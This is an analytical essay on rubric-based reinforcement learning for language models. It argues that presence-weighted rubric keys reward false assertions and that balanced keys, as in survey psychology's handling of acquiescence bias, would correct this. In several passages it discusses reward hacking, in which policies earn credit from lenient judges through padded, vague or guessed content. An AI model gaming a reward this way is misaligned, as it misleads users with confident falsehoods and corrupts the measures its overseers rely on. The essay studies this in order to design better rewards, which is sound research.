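# Balanced Keys in Reward Rubrics: Penalizing False Assertions as Well as Omissions

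## How a rubric becomes a reward, and what its key leaves out

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks whose answers no program can check. In mathematics and programming, a computer can assign the reward automatically by comparing an answer with the known solution or running code against tests. No comparable check exists for a response to a patient who asks why a foot turns red after ankle surgery. For such prompts, developers use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria specific to that prompt. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria a response meets, and the weighted result becomes the reward. The model being trained is called the policy, because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule for producing responses.

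A rubric's key, a term from psychological testing, determines which statements earn reward and which lose it. Most criteria in current rubrics check whether a response included something true or useful. Under such a key, a response can gain reward by asserting more, and it loses little when some of its assertions are false. One possible remedy is a balanced key, in which a false assertion can lose about as much reward as a true one can earn. It is harder than one might expect to tell whether current keys already include such penalties, because several apparent penalties for false claims penalize something else.

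### From prompt to update

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in a loop that later studies have largely kept. For each medical or scientific question, the policy wrote 16 responses without seeing the rubric, sampled with enough randomness that they differed. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, then scored each response using the rubric. The training algorithm made the policy more likely to produce responses like the high-scoring ones and less likely to produce responses like the low-scoring ones. The loop ran for 300 steps.

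The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO values a response only against the others sampled for the same prompt. If the $G$ responses in a group have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the "advantage" of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If four responses receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. The best response therefore gets an advantage of about +1.4, the worst gets about −1.4, and the middle two get zero. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the update as a comparison of several answers to one question.

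If all 16 responses satisfy a criterion, or all 16 miss it, the criterion shifts every score equally and drops out of the comparison. A false statement that no criterion covers doesn't affect the comparison either. But the advantage is calculated for the whole response and applied equally to every word in it, so a false sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely along with everything around it. Over many samples, this effect would cancel out if false sentences were equally common in high-scoring and low-scoring answers, but not if whatever earns points also tends to introduce errors.

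### The weighted sum and its penalties

For item $j$, let $w_j$ be the weight and let $c_j$ be 1 if the judge finds that the response meets the item and 0 otherwise. The basic reward is the share of the total weight that the response collects:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. They also tried an implicit version, where the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the explicit formula with a set of about 110,000 prompts and machine-written rubrics. That set has since become common training material.

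So far every item describes something good. Rubrics can also list faults, and there are two ways to put a fault into the sum. One is to give it a negative weight and charge that weight whenever the judge finds the fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) writes the result as

$$R_{\text{charge}} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right),$$

where the denominator counts only the positive weights and "clip" moves totals below 0 up to 0 and totals above 1 down to 1. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria by physicians, also subtracts points for faults and divides by the positive points alone.

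The other way pays the response for avoiding the fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use

$$R_{\text{avoid}} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i c_i + \sum_{i:\,w_i<0} |w_i|(1-c_i)}{\sum_i |w_i|}.$$

These look like different attitudes to punishment, but for a policy under GRPO they come to nearly the same thing. Write $P$ for the total of the positive weights and $N$ for the total size of the negative ones. As long as no clipping occurs, a line of algebra gives

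$$R_{\text{avoid}} = \frac{P \cdot R_{\text{charge}} + N}{P + N}.$$

The second reward is therefore the first one scaled down and shifted upward. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the shift, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scaling, so the advantages are identical. The reported score does change. Mahmoud and colleagues scored one model's HealthBench answers both ways, and the untrained model got 0.212 under the original rule and 0.474 under the avoidance rule. After training, the scores were 0.308 and 0.539. The checkpoints in between ranked in the same order under both rules.

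Clipping is the exception. Once the charges against a response exceed its credits, its reward is zero, and any further fault is free.

### The sodium bicarbonate rubric

RaR-Medicine, the medical training set from Gunjal and colleagues, includes, for example, a question about a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (a blood pH of 7.05 and a base deficit of −40 mEq/L). It asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq for a full correction but recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting too fast is dangerous. GPT-4o wrote the data set's rubrics with access to the reference answers, and its rubric for this question has seven items.

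| Item | Category | Weight | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicarbonate calculation | Essential | 5 | The formula: base deficit × body weight × 0.3 |
| Safe dosing recommendation | Essential | 5 | About 150 mEq over the first four hours |
| Partial correction justification | Important | 4 | Why only a partial correction comes first |
| Step-by-step calculation | Important | 3 | The working that leads to 780 mEq |
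| Patient data accuracy | Important | 3 | The patient's weight and blood values |
| Base deficit interpretation | Optional | 2 | That −40 mEq/L means severe acidosis |
| Avoid overcorrection risk | Pitfall | −1 | No mention of the risks of rapid overcorrection, if the full amount is given |

Six items award points for including something, for a total of 22 points. The seventh is a "pitfall", the data set's word for a negative criterion, and it is the only item that deducts anything. It takes one point from an answer that gives the full calculated amount without mentioning a risk. An answer can therefore recommend the full 780 mEq and avoid the deduction by adding a sentence about the risks, although one could argue that the item is aimed at a dangerous recommendation because it applies only to answers that give the full amount.

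Suppose an answer does the calculation correctly, uses the patient's data, and interprets the base deficit, but doesn't recommend a dose. It earns 13 of 22 points, for a reward of 0.59. A second answer does the same but then tells the reader to give all 780 mEq within four hours, more than five times the recommended dose, with no warning. It also earns 13 points but loses 1, for a reward of 0.55. If it includes the warning, its reward is 0.59, the same as the first answer's. Recommending the wrong dose therefore lowers the reward by at most 1/22 compared with recommending none.

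An answer loses no points for errors on other subjects. One that scores 22 out of 22 would keep that score even if it also stated that bicarbonate has no effect on potassium, when bicarbonate can lower potassium dangerously.

The weights in the table are the published ones. In training with explicit aggregation, Gunjal and colleagues replaced them with a fixed weight for each category: 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. They also reworded pitfalls in positive form, so that a response earned the 0.9 by satisfying them. This raises the pitfall's share of this rubric's total from a twenty-third to about a sixth, but the score still depends on whether the response includes certain content. In positive form the item would read roughly "mentions the risks of rapid overcorrection", which largely repeats the item about partial correction.

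### Sign, wording and direction

The bicarbonate item shows that a weight of −1 in a rubric doesn't necessarily mean the key penalizes errors. The sign of an item's weight, its wording and the direction of its keying are separate properties. Only the direction matters for balance, because it concerns whether asserting something can reduce the response's reward.

Items from other rubrics combine these properties in different ways. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for legal and financial reasoning, gives as a model negative criterion one that penalizes a response for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code when that section is irrelevant to the question. HealthBench has negative items that penalize omissions instead. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench with physician review, describes a case about leg cramps in which one item is worth −10 if the response "fails to advise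 the user to seek immediate medical care" under certain conditions. Another item gives +10 for the same advice, so the rubric scores one behaviour twice. Mahmoud and colleagues quote a RubricHub item with a positive weight that asks the response not to fabricate eligibility criteria, so a response that fabricates them forfeits the points.

| Item | Weight | Wording | What costs reward |
|---|---|---|---|
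| Recommends about 150 mEq (RaR-Medicine) | Positive | Affirmative | Silence, or a different dose |
| Does not mention overcorrection risks (RaR-Medicine) | Negative | Negated | Silence |
| Fails to advise immediate care (HealthBench) | Negative | "Fails to" | Silence |
| Discusses Section 355 (PRBench) | Negative | Affirmative | An irrelevant assertion |
| Does not fabricate eligibility criteria (RubricHub) | Positive | Negated | A false assertion |

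Rubric writers sometimes give an item the wrong sign. One RaR-Science rubric asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. Under its pitfall item, the answer "must not incorrectly assume" that a constant for ionic compounds settles the question. The item has a weight of −1, so, read literally, a good answer satisfies it and loses a point. The positive rewording in training presumably removed the contradiction, but applying the formula that deducts points directly to the published rubric would penalize the right behaviour. In *JHealthBench-L*, physicians found a similar inversion in HealthBench and corrected it by keeping the affirmative text and changing the points to +8.

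The last column of the table involves three kinds of failure. An omission leaves out something the answer needed, a false assertion says something untrue, and an irrelevant assertion doesn't belong in the answer even if it is true. A policy fixes an omission by writing more, and fixes the other two by writing less or writing something else. *IatroBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, scores harm from omission on a scale of 0 to 4 and harm from saying wrong things on a separate scale of 0 to 3. PRBench combines the two in its middle band of negative scores, which covers significant "errors or omissions". *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on the care of nasopharyngeal cancer, has negative items of both kinds. For an error, its judge must point to specific offending content in the response, and for an omission, it must confirm that the information is absent.

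Presence items, which a response meets by including something, catch some false assertions. If the key requires 150 mEq and the response gives 780, the response misses the item. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 490 pairs of medical answers, one correct and one with a plausible falsehood, under rubrics made by RubricHub's method. About 79% of the criteria concerned specific facts. When Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria, the rubrics' ability to rank the correct answer higher on hard pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, where 0.5 is chance, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. The conditions were favourable because the rubric generator had information about the correct answer.

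A presence item lowers the score for a false statement only when that statement replaces the true one the item asks for, and even then the answer loses no more than it would for saying nothing. Farrow and colleagues give an example in which an answer with a hundredfold error in a drug dose receives a score indistinguishable from that of the safe original.

### How lopsided the keys are

To measure the imbalance, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts by what the judge has to check. Items counted as presence-based if they reward a response for containing something, and as absence-based if they require the judge to verify correctness or require something to be missing. The researchers then added up the weights of each type, and did the same for HealthBench.

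| What the item checks | RubricHub, % of weight | HealthBench, % of weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Lists certain entities | 17.9 | 12.6 |
| Makes a specific assertion | 49.4 | 31.6 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 18.6 |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3 | 8.6 |
| **All presence items** | **90.2** | **76.1** |
| Is verifiably correct | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Respects a constraint | 5.0 | 14.7 |
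| **All absence items** | **8.6** | **22.5** |
| Other | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The model that sorted the items will have made mistakes, and some items are hard even for people to classify. The leg-cramp criterion describes a fault and has negative points, yet a response satisfies it by including advice. If the model classified items like that as absence items, HealthBench's 22.5% overstates how much of its weight guards against bad content, and the real imbalance is larger. It would take a great many errors in the other direction to bring the 90 to 9 ratio close to balance.

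RubricHub's own sample rubric for the question about the red foot after ankle surgery is an example of such a key, with 30 items worth 228 points. Four items, worth 38 points in total, reward some version of the explanation that gravity makes blood pool in the foot. The exact phrase "dependent rubor", with a definition, earns 10 points, and a closing disclaimer that contains the sentence "I am an AI assistant" earns 8. Only one item is purely about avoiding something. It requires that the response not contradict post-surgical instructions or suggest that the patient ignore worsening symptoms, and it is worth 8 points, or 3.5% of the total. Two others include a short "without" clause about dismissing risks or suggesting risky treatments. A response that explained the pooling correctly and then invented a statistic about blood clots would lose no points for the invention.

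The available figures for the two data sets from Gunjal and colleagues are item counts, so they can't be compared directly with the shares of weight above. Pitfalls make up 13.1% of the items in RaR-Medicine and 14.5% in RaR-Science, or about 16% and 18% of total weight under the category weights used in training. These are upper limits on the share of weight that penalizes false or irrelevant assertions through pitfalls, and the true shares are probably well below them. The prompt that generated the medical rubrics requires each pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and "Does not mention" can only describe an omission. The sample pitfalls in both the medical and science prompts are of the "Does not mention" kind.

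RubricHub's prompt for writing penalties also focuses on omissions. It mostly covers failures such as missing components, cautions, structure or requests for clarification, and only occasionally mentions unsafe instructions or contradicted constraints. In any case, Li and colleagues settled on using only positive weights for training.

Part of the cause is how people and models write rubrics. A writer with a good reference answer can turn each of its points into an item. No comparable document lists the false things a response might say. Mahmoud and colleagues make this point about enumeration, and *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) adds that negative criteria name only the errors their author anticipated. This is a difficulty for balanced keys, though perhaps a smaller one than it first appears, because a key can make errors lower the reward on average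 without listing every one. Calculation and evidence are needed to determine how many errors it would have to list and what the tradeoffs would be.

Researchers disagree about what to change. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), which describes a benchmark of Saudi dialect, argues briefly for a balanced key, one that deducts points for false assertions, because positive criteria alone credit the correct parts of an answer and ignore the harm done by the incorrect parts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead faults the practice of adding up points, which lets a policy make up for a missed critical decision with easy points elsewhere. It would group criteria and give credit only when all the criteria in a group are met. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, would keep the rubric as a measure of coverage and add a measure of precision, the share of the whole response that is both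 correct and necessary. A falsehood would then count against the response even if no rubric item covered it.

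## What survey research learned from scales keyed in one direction

The balanced key comes from psychological testing, where researchers found a similar imbalance in the 1940s. If every "agree" raises a person's score, the score reflects both the trait being measured and the person's readiness to agree, which psychologists call acquiescence. They usually correct for it by adding reversed items, where agreeing lowers the score. Reversed items work in theory and often in practice, but they have drawbacks, and some survey researchers prefer not to use them.

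### Students who answer "true" when in doubt

Lee Cronbach, an educational psychologist, studied acquiescence in a series of papers between 1941 and 1950, starting with true-false exams. *Manipulating Response Set in the True-False Test* (Knight, 1972) summarizes his findings. Students got more of the true statements right than the false ones, but the false statements were the more reliable and valid test of what students knew. Cronbach's explanation was that a response tendency matters only when the student is unsure (1946, quoted in *True or False?*, Primi, De Fruyt and colleagues, 2019). Students who don't know the answer tend to guess "true", which earns credit on true statements but not on false ones, so scores on the true statements reflect acquiescence as well as knowledge.

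Knight also cites Cronbach's example of a ten-item test on which two students guess blindly. One marks five statements true and five false, while the other marks seven true.

| Key | Statements marked true | Best possible score | Worst possible score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 true, 5 false | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 true, 5 false | 7 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 true, 3 false | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
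| 7 true, 3 false | 7 | 10 | 4 | 5.8 |

The averages assume that the students scatter their marks at random. On the even key, both students average 5, so a habit of answering "true" narrows the range of possible scores but neither raises nor lowers the average. On the uneven key, the habit adds 0.8 of a point on average, and a student who marked everything true would score 7 without reading a single statement.

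The habit of agreeing is hard to correct with instructions. Cronbach wrote new test instructions to reduce it, and they failed. Knight found that instructions emphasizing one answer shifted the tendency, though not always toward that answer, and that the order of the answer options made no difference. The bias fell almost to zero only when Knight dropped the "true" and "false" labels and had students choose between two answers. *Response tendency in a questionnaire without questions* reports that 197 Dutch psychology students preferred "yes", "true" and "satisfied" to their opposites even on a form that had answer options but no questions.

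### The F scale and the dispute over yea-saying

The most famous scale with this defect appeared in *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), by Theodor Adorno, Else Frenkel-Brunswik, Daniel Levinson and Nevitt Sanford. Their F scale (for "fascism") consisted of strongly worded opinions, and agreeing with any of them counted as authoritarian. Scores on it correlated with ethnocentrism, misanthropy, xenophobia, suggestibility and much else. *The Measurement of Authoritarian Attitudes* (1956) warned that acquiescence might contribute more to these correlations than the content of the items. If agreement raises the score on two questionnaires, people who agree with everything will score high on both, and the scores will correlate even if the traits are unrelated.

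Several psychologists tested this by writing a reversed F scale, with each opinion turned into its opposite. Scores on the two versions should have been strongly related, but they correlated only 0.20, according to *Factors Defined by Negatively Keyed Items* (Schmitt and Stults, 1985). Earlier surveys had also shown that people with less schooling were more authoritarian. In political science, *The American Voter* (1960) traced this entirely to their greater tendency to agree with statements of any kind, as *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (Hill and Roberts, 2023) recounts.

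A correlation of 0.20 may also arise because opposites are hard to write for broad opinions. Someone can sensibly agree both that children need discipline and that they need freedom, but a scorer would count those answers as contradictory.

Leonard Rorer attacked this line of research in a 1965 article called "The Great Response-Style Myth". If acquiescence were a general trait, a person who showed it on one questionnaire should show it on others, but different measures of acquiescence barely correlated. Rorer and Lewis Goldberg also reversed the items of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical questionnaire. As Schmitt and Stults note, the reversed scales correlated highly with the originals, which suggests that acquiescence had little effect on the scores.

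*Acquiescent Response Tendency* (2005), by the psychologist John Ray, argues that the weak correlations don't excuse one-directional scales. Several studies had found that acquiescence itself correlates with other variables, so any finding from such a scale has at least two possible explanations, and a careful researcher would rule one of them out in advance. Later work also weakened Rorer's claim that the tendency isn't stable. *Response Styles in Survey Research* (Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, 2013) cites a study in which the same respondents showed consistent acquiescence over four years.

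Peabody's *Authoritarianism Scales and Response Bias* (1966) probably still offers the best reconciliation of the two sides. It accepts that response bias is a major factor on authoritarianism scales, which use ambiguous items and score all of them in one direction, but not on the MMPI. On this view, people agree when they are uncertain what to answer rather than mechanically, which was also Cronbach's view of exams. *The Psychology of Acquiescence* (Messick, 1966) likewise traces the original concept to differences in how often people agree with items they are at a loss to answer. Rorer was right that acquiescence doesn't affect every questionnaire equally, because it depends on how much the respondent knows or has thought about the question.

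### How reversed items cancel the bias

A simple model shows what reversed items do. Let $x_{ij}$ be person $i$'s answer to item $j$, measured from the midpoint of a five-point scale, so that −2 means "strongly disagree" and +2 means "strongly agree". Then

$$x_{ij} = k_j \lambda_j \theta_i + a_i + e_{ij}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the person's level of the trait, and the loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the item reflects it. The direction $k_j$ is +1 for a regular item and −1 for a reversed one. Acquiescence, $a_i$, is the person's tendency to agree regardless of the item's direction, and $e_{ij}$ is random error.

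Before adding up the answers, the researcher flips those to reversed items, which amounts to multiplying each answer by $k_j$. With $n_+$ regular and $n_-$ reversed items, the total is

$$S_i = \theta_i \sum_j \lambda_j + a_i\,(n_+ - n_-) + \text{error}.$$

Every item adds to the measure of the trait, but acquiescence affects the total score only to the extent that items keyed in one direction outnumber those keyed in the other. It cancels out when there are equal numbers of each.

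Suppose a scale has ten items with loadings of 1 and no error. Ana has a trait level of 1 and no acquiescence, while Ben has a trait level of 0.2 and an acquiescence of 1. Ben answers 1.2 on regular items and 0.8 on reversed ones, so he agrees with statements that contradict each other.

| Regular items | Reversed items | Ana's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
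| 7 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 2 |

On the one-directional scale, Ben outscores Ana, though he has a fifth of her trait level. Reversing one item in ten removes a fifth of the bias and gives them equal scores. The resulting nine-to-one ratio of forward to reversed items is close to the ratio of presence to absence weight that Mahmoud and colleagues measured in RubricHub.

A key with equal numbers of regular and reversed items cancels acquiescence only if acquiescence shifts answers to both kinds by the same amount. If it moved Ben's answers by 1 on regular items but by 0.6 on reversed ones, then five items of each kind would leave 5 − 3 = 2 points of bias in the total. Hare and Peabody describe a similar problem in authoritarianism scales with equal numbers of items in each direction. Answers to the authoritarian items varied more, so those items carried more weight in the total, and a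 tendency to agree still raised the authoritarianism score.

Even when a balanced scale cancels acquiescence perfectly, it can't recover an opinion that the answers don't contain. A person who strongly agrees with all ten items gets a total of zero, the same as a person who chose the midpoint every time. Krosnick and Presser (2009) object in *Question and Questionnaire Design* that balanced scales put acquiescent respondents in the middle, when there is no particular reason to think they belong there. They would rather replace agree-disagree questions with ones whose answer options name the positions.

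### How large the effect is

Krosnick and Presser put the average acquiescence effect at about ten percentage points. In ten studies that gave people either a statement or its opposite, an average of 52% agreed with the statement, but only 42% disagreed with the opposite. The effect varied widely across studies, as one would expect if acquiescence depends on uncertainty.

Hill and Roberts looked for acquiescence bias in surveys about conspiracy theories and political facts, where many respondents are seeing the claim for the first time. Of 28 earlier studies that had asked people about false or conspiratorial statements, 27 used agree-disagree, yes-no or true-false answers. Hill and Roberts ran six surveys in the United States and China with 53 questions, many of them from those earlier studies, and wrote a second version of each question with the opposite meaning. Each respondent saw one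 randomly chosen version of each question. For example, some read that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others read that he had not. For both versions, the researchers counted how many people endorsed the original claim.

On 52 of the 53 questions, the original wording produced the higher figure. The exception was a question about government planning of the September 11 attacks, and Hill and Roberts suspect that they worded its reversed version badly. The gap was small on some questions and large on others. The claim that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server in October 2016 was endorsed by 64% of respondents under the original wording and 22% under the reversed wording. The claim was true, so a survey using only the original wording would have suggested that most of the public knew it, just as such a survey about a false rumour would have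 overstated how many people believed it.

Hill and Roberts correct for acquiescence by applying the cancellation model to a single question. If acquiescence adds $\delta$ to one version and subtracts it from the other, averaging the two results removes it. For the FBI question, this gives 43% endorsement and a bias of 21 points. They point out that they haven't tested whether the bias is equally large in both versions, and they advise researchers to report the two results separately as well.

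Acquiescence was about as common on questions of political fact as on conspiracy theories, even when respondents earned money for correct answers. This makes sense because someone who has no idea whether a statement is true is no more likely to earn the money by answering "false". The bias also differed between people. Respondents were more inclined to endorse widely reported fake headlines that suited their politics, but the difference was 0.150 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the original wording and only 0.083 with the reversed wording. Reversing the question therefore removed nearly half of the apparent partisan effect.

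Primi and colleagues tested Cronbach's idea that false items are more valid. They gave a questionnaire on social and emotional skills to 12,987 students in 425 public schools in the Brazilian state of São Paulo. It covered five traits, such as conscientiousness and open-mindedness, with equal numbers of regular and reversed items for each. The researchers scored the two sets of items separately and checked how well each predicted the students' results on the state's standardized language and mathematics tests. They then repeated the analysis after correcting for acquiescence by subtracting each student's average answer, calculated before the reversed items were flipped, from all of that student's answers. Because the questionnaire was balanced, this average showed how far the student leaned toward agreement.

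| Average over the five traits | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of regular items with language scores | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Correlation of reversed items with language scores | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Correlation of regular items with mathematics scores | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Correlation of reversed items with mathematics scores | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Correlation between regular and reversed items | 0.26 | 0.70 |

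Before the correction, the reversed items predicted language scores more than twice as well as the regular ones. Students who agree with everything tend to do slightly worse at school. Their agreement inflates their scores on regular items, which hides the link between skill and achievement, and lowers their scores on reversed items, which exaggerates the link.

The case for using both regular and reversed items is much better than the case for the researchers' suggestion that someone in a hurry might do best with reversed items alone. Using both makes it possible to correct for acquiescence, and the correction doubled how well the regular items predicted language scores. In the researchers' own table, the correction also removed the reversed items' advantage, so part of that advantage came from acquiescence. A questionnaire with only reversed items is as lopsided as one with only regular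 items.

The mean answer was 2.92 on a scale whose midpoint is 3, so the average student didn't lean toward agreement. But students differed in how much they tended to agree, with a standard deviation of 0.35, and those differences distorted the correlations. A bias that raised everyone's score by the same amount would have left every correlation unchanged.

### Claims to know things that don't exist

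Researchers use reversed items to detect people who agree with contradictory statements, and the over-claiming technique to detect people who say they know things they don't. Delroy Paulhus and colleagues published the best-known version of the technique in 2003. Respondents rate how familiar they are with names, events and terms from fields such as history, science and literature. About one item in five is a foil, a plausible name for something that doesn't exist.

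The analysis comes from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to separate a radar operator's ability to see a blip from the operator's willingness to report one. The hit rate, $H$, is the share of real items that a respondent claims to know, and the false-alarm rate, $F$, is the share of foils that the respondent claims to know. The difference, $H - F$, is a simple index of knowledge, and the average, $(H + F)/2$, is a simple index of readiness to claim knowledge.

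Suppose two respondents each claim to know 80% of the real items, but one also claims 10% of the foils and the other 60%. Without the foils, they would look equally well informed. With them, the first has a knowledge index of 0.70 and a claiming index of 0.45, and the second has 0.20 and 0.70. The foils show that most of the second respondent's apparent knowledge was a willingness to say yes.

Foils have an advantage over reversed items because nobody has to write a true opposite or read a "not". A foil is something an honest, well-informed person wouldn't claim, but it has to be believable. A name that everyone recognizes as a joke won't fool anyone, though if the name is too close to a real one, people may claim it by mistake. The false item in a rubric, a specific false statement that lowers the reward if the response asserts it, is more like a foil than a reversed item.

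### The case against reversed items

Many researchers who have worked with reversed items would drop them. Primi and colleagues cite several, including Eric van Sonderen and colleagues, who in a 2013 paper preferred instruments with every item worded in the same direction. Critics say that people misread reversed items, that the items correlate poorly with the rest of the scale, and that they produce patterns researchers mistake for psychological phenomena.

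Schmitt and Stults showed that a small share of careless respondents can make reversed items appear to measure something separate. They simulated 400 people answering 30 items, with 4, 8 or 12 of the items reversed. The simulations used three sets of correlations from real data, one from raters' scores in an assessment center and two from questionnaire answers. Careless respondents were assumed to read the first few items, work out what the questionnaire was about, and give the same kind of answer to all the rest. With 5% careless respondents, the reversed items began to cluster. With 10%, a factor analysis (a method that groups items by how they correlate) showed a distinct factor made up mainly of reversed items. With 15%, every reversed item fell into it. A researcher who found such a factor in real data might well have named it and built a theory around it. Psychologists have argued over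 whether positive and negative self-esteem are separate traits because of a similar split in a popular self-esteem scale. The simulation shows that carelessness could produce these factors, but not how often it has.

Acquiescence can produce the same split, in which case the reversed items aren't the cause. In the data from Primi and colleagues, an analysis of the raw answers recovered only three of the five intended traits, but all five appeared after correcting for acquiescence. Acquiescence also explains some of the reliability that scales seem to lose when they include reversed items. The usual index of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, rises when items correlate with each other. Acquiescence makes items keyed in the same direction correlate, so a one-directional scale can have a high alpha partly because it consistently measures yea-saying. In the Brazilian study, the average alphas were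 0.75 for regular items and 0.77 for reversed items, and both fell to 0.66 once the researchers removed acquiescence.

Misreading does occur, and *Reversed Item Bias* (Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert, 2013) distinguishes three sources of it by the stage of answering that each affects. Carelessness affects the first stage, when respondents fail to take in what the item says. Confirmation bias affects the search of memory, so a person who reads "I tend to be talkative" recalls talkative moments, and one who reads "I tend to be quiet" recalls quiet ones. Acquiescence affects the last stage, when the person picks an answer from the scale.

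The distinction is useful in practice because a questionnaire's layout should affect carelessness but not acquiescence. Weijters and colleagues expect carelessness to be worst when a reversed item follows a block of regular items on the same subject, because by then respondents think they know what is coming. Scattering the items among unrelated ones should reduce it. They tested the model on 306 British adults with a self-esteem scale and 595 American adults with an optimism scale, using three layouts and varying whether regular or reversed items came first.

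Wording matters as well as placement. Weijters and Baumgartner (2012), in *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys*, treat reversal and negation as different properties. An item is reversed if agreement indicates less of the trait, and negated if it contains "not" or a similar word. On a scale that measures how talkative people are, the four combinations look like this:

| | No negation | Negation |
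|---|---|---|
| **Regular** | I am talkative | I am not quiet |
| **Reversed** | I am quiet | I am not talkative |

After a review that included 1,330 items from marketing research, Weijters and Baumgartner recommend that researchers keep using reversed items, with caution. Reversed items help control acquiescence, interrupt people who have stopped reading, and cover parts of a trait that regular items leave out. Negation by itself has none of these benefits. "I am not quiet" can be misread and does nothing for balance, so there is little reason to use it. "I am quiet" provides balance without a "not" to overlook, and it should be the first choice when a good opposite exists. "I am not talkative" is a fallback for traits without one. Primi and colleagues likewise limit their recommendation to items written as opposites.

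Reversing an item with an opposite word also has a drawback, since a person can be neither talkative nor quiet. Adding "not" reverses the item more exactly but makes the sentence harder to read. Hill and Roberts mostly added "not", and misreadings of it may explain some of their gaps, but not all. In the question about Barack Obama's birthplace, the original wording contained the "not" and the reversed one didn't, yet the gap in China was 43 points in the usual direction. On balance, the objections seem to me to concern how to write reversed items and where to put them more than whether to include them. The exception is when nobody can write a fair opposite, because adding a poor one makes the scale worse.

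### The policy and the judge as respondents

A policy trained on presence items is in much the same position as Cronbach's weak student, because the key rewards it both for producing correct information and for readily asserting something when it can't. But the comparison fails in two ways that affect what a balanced key would have to do.

Questionnaire respondents must accept or reject every false statement, but a policy writes without seeing the rubric, so a false item affects the reward only when a response happens to contain that falsehood. Ten true and ten false items that make a balanced questionnaire could therefore still make a lopsided rubric, because responses will contain many of the true statements and few of the listed false ones.

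The larger difference is that survey respondents aren't trained on the key. Their scores don't change how they answer the next questionnaire, so a researcher can subtract the bias afterwards. Reinforcement learning feeds each score back into the policy, so a lopsided key helps create the bias that it fails to measure. Knight describes a small human precedent in experiments from the 1960s, where experimenters had people answer test items and then told them the correct answers. People who were told that the ambiguous items were "true" went on answering "true" to ambiguous items in later tests, and people who were told they were "false" learned the opposite habit.

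A balanced key used to train a policy must change the policy's incentive to guess, and cancelling the bias in its scores may not be enough. On Cronbach's even key, the student who marked seven statements true averaged the same score as the one who marked five. A policy rewarded that way would neither gain nor lose by guessing, so whether it stops depends on the size of the penalty for a false claim relative to the chance of being right. According to the encyclopedia entry *Response Sets*, exam penalties for guessing reduce it on average, but bolder students still guess more than cautious ones. Training can in principle go further than an exam warning, because it acts directly on the policy's willingness to guess.

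The judge resembles the survey respondent more closely, since each criterion is in effect a true-false question about the response. A judge that tends to answer "met" when the evidence is unclear will give too much credit on presence items. On absence items, the effect depends on the wording. For the RubricHub criterion about fabricated eligibility criteria, the judge would let too many fabrications pass if the wording were "does not fabricate eligibility criteria" with a positive weight, but would penalize too many honest answers if it were "fabricates eligibility criteria" with a negative weight.

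This qualifies the earlier result that penalizing a fault and rewarding its avoidance are nearly equivalent under GRPO. That result assumes a single verdict, which the formula can count as a penalty or a reward. If a developer instead rewords the item and asks the judge again, the two verdicts may not be opposites, just as human respondents' answers often aren't.

Under GRPO, a judge that raised every score by the same amount would do no harm, because the advantages would stay the same. Similarly, a uniform tendency to agree would not have changed the correlations in the Brazilian study. Leniency becomes a problem when it varies from one response to another. If a judge gives the benefit of the doubt more often to long or vague answers, for example, the policy can earn reward by writing them.

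The objections about misreading apply only to the judge, since the policy never sees the items. Whether judge models misread negative criteria as people do is an empirical question. If they do, current rubrics make misreading easy. In RubricHub's rubric for the red foot after ankle surgery, one of the 30 items is purely about avoiding something, which is close to the layout in which Weijters and colleagues expect human readers to be most careless.

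## What a false claim has to cost: the arithmetic of a balanced key

A penalty discourages guessing only if a doubtful claim loses more points on average than it gains. That depends on how many points a true claim earns, how many a false one loses, and how often the key covers each. The calculation makes a strong case for balance, but it also shows why adding a few negative items to a rubric may have almost no effect.

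### Ten statements and three policies

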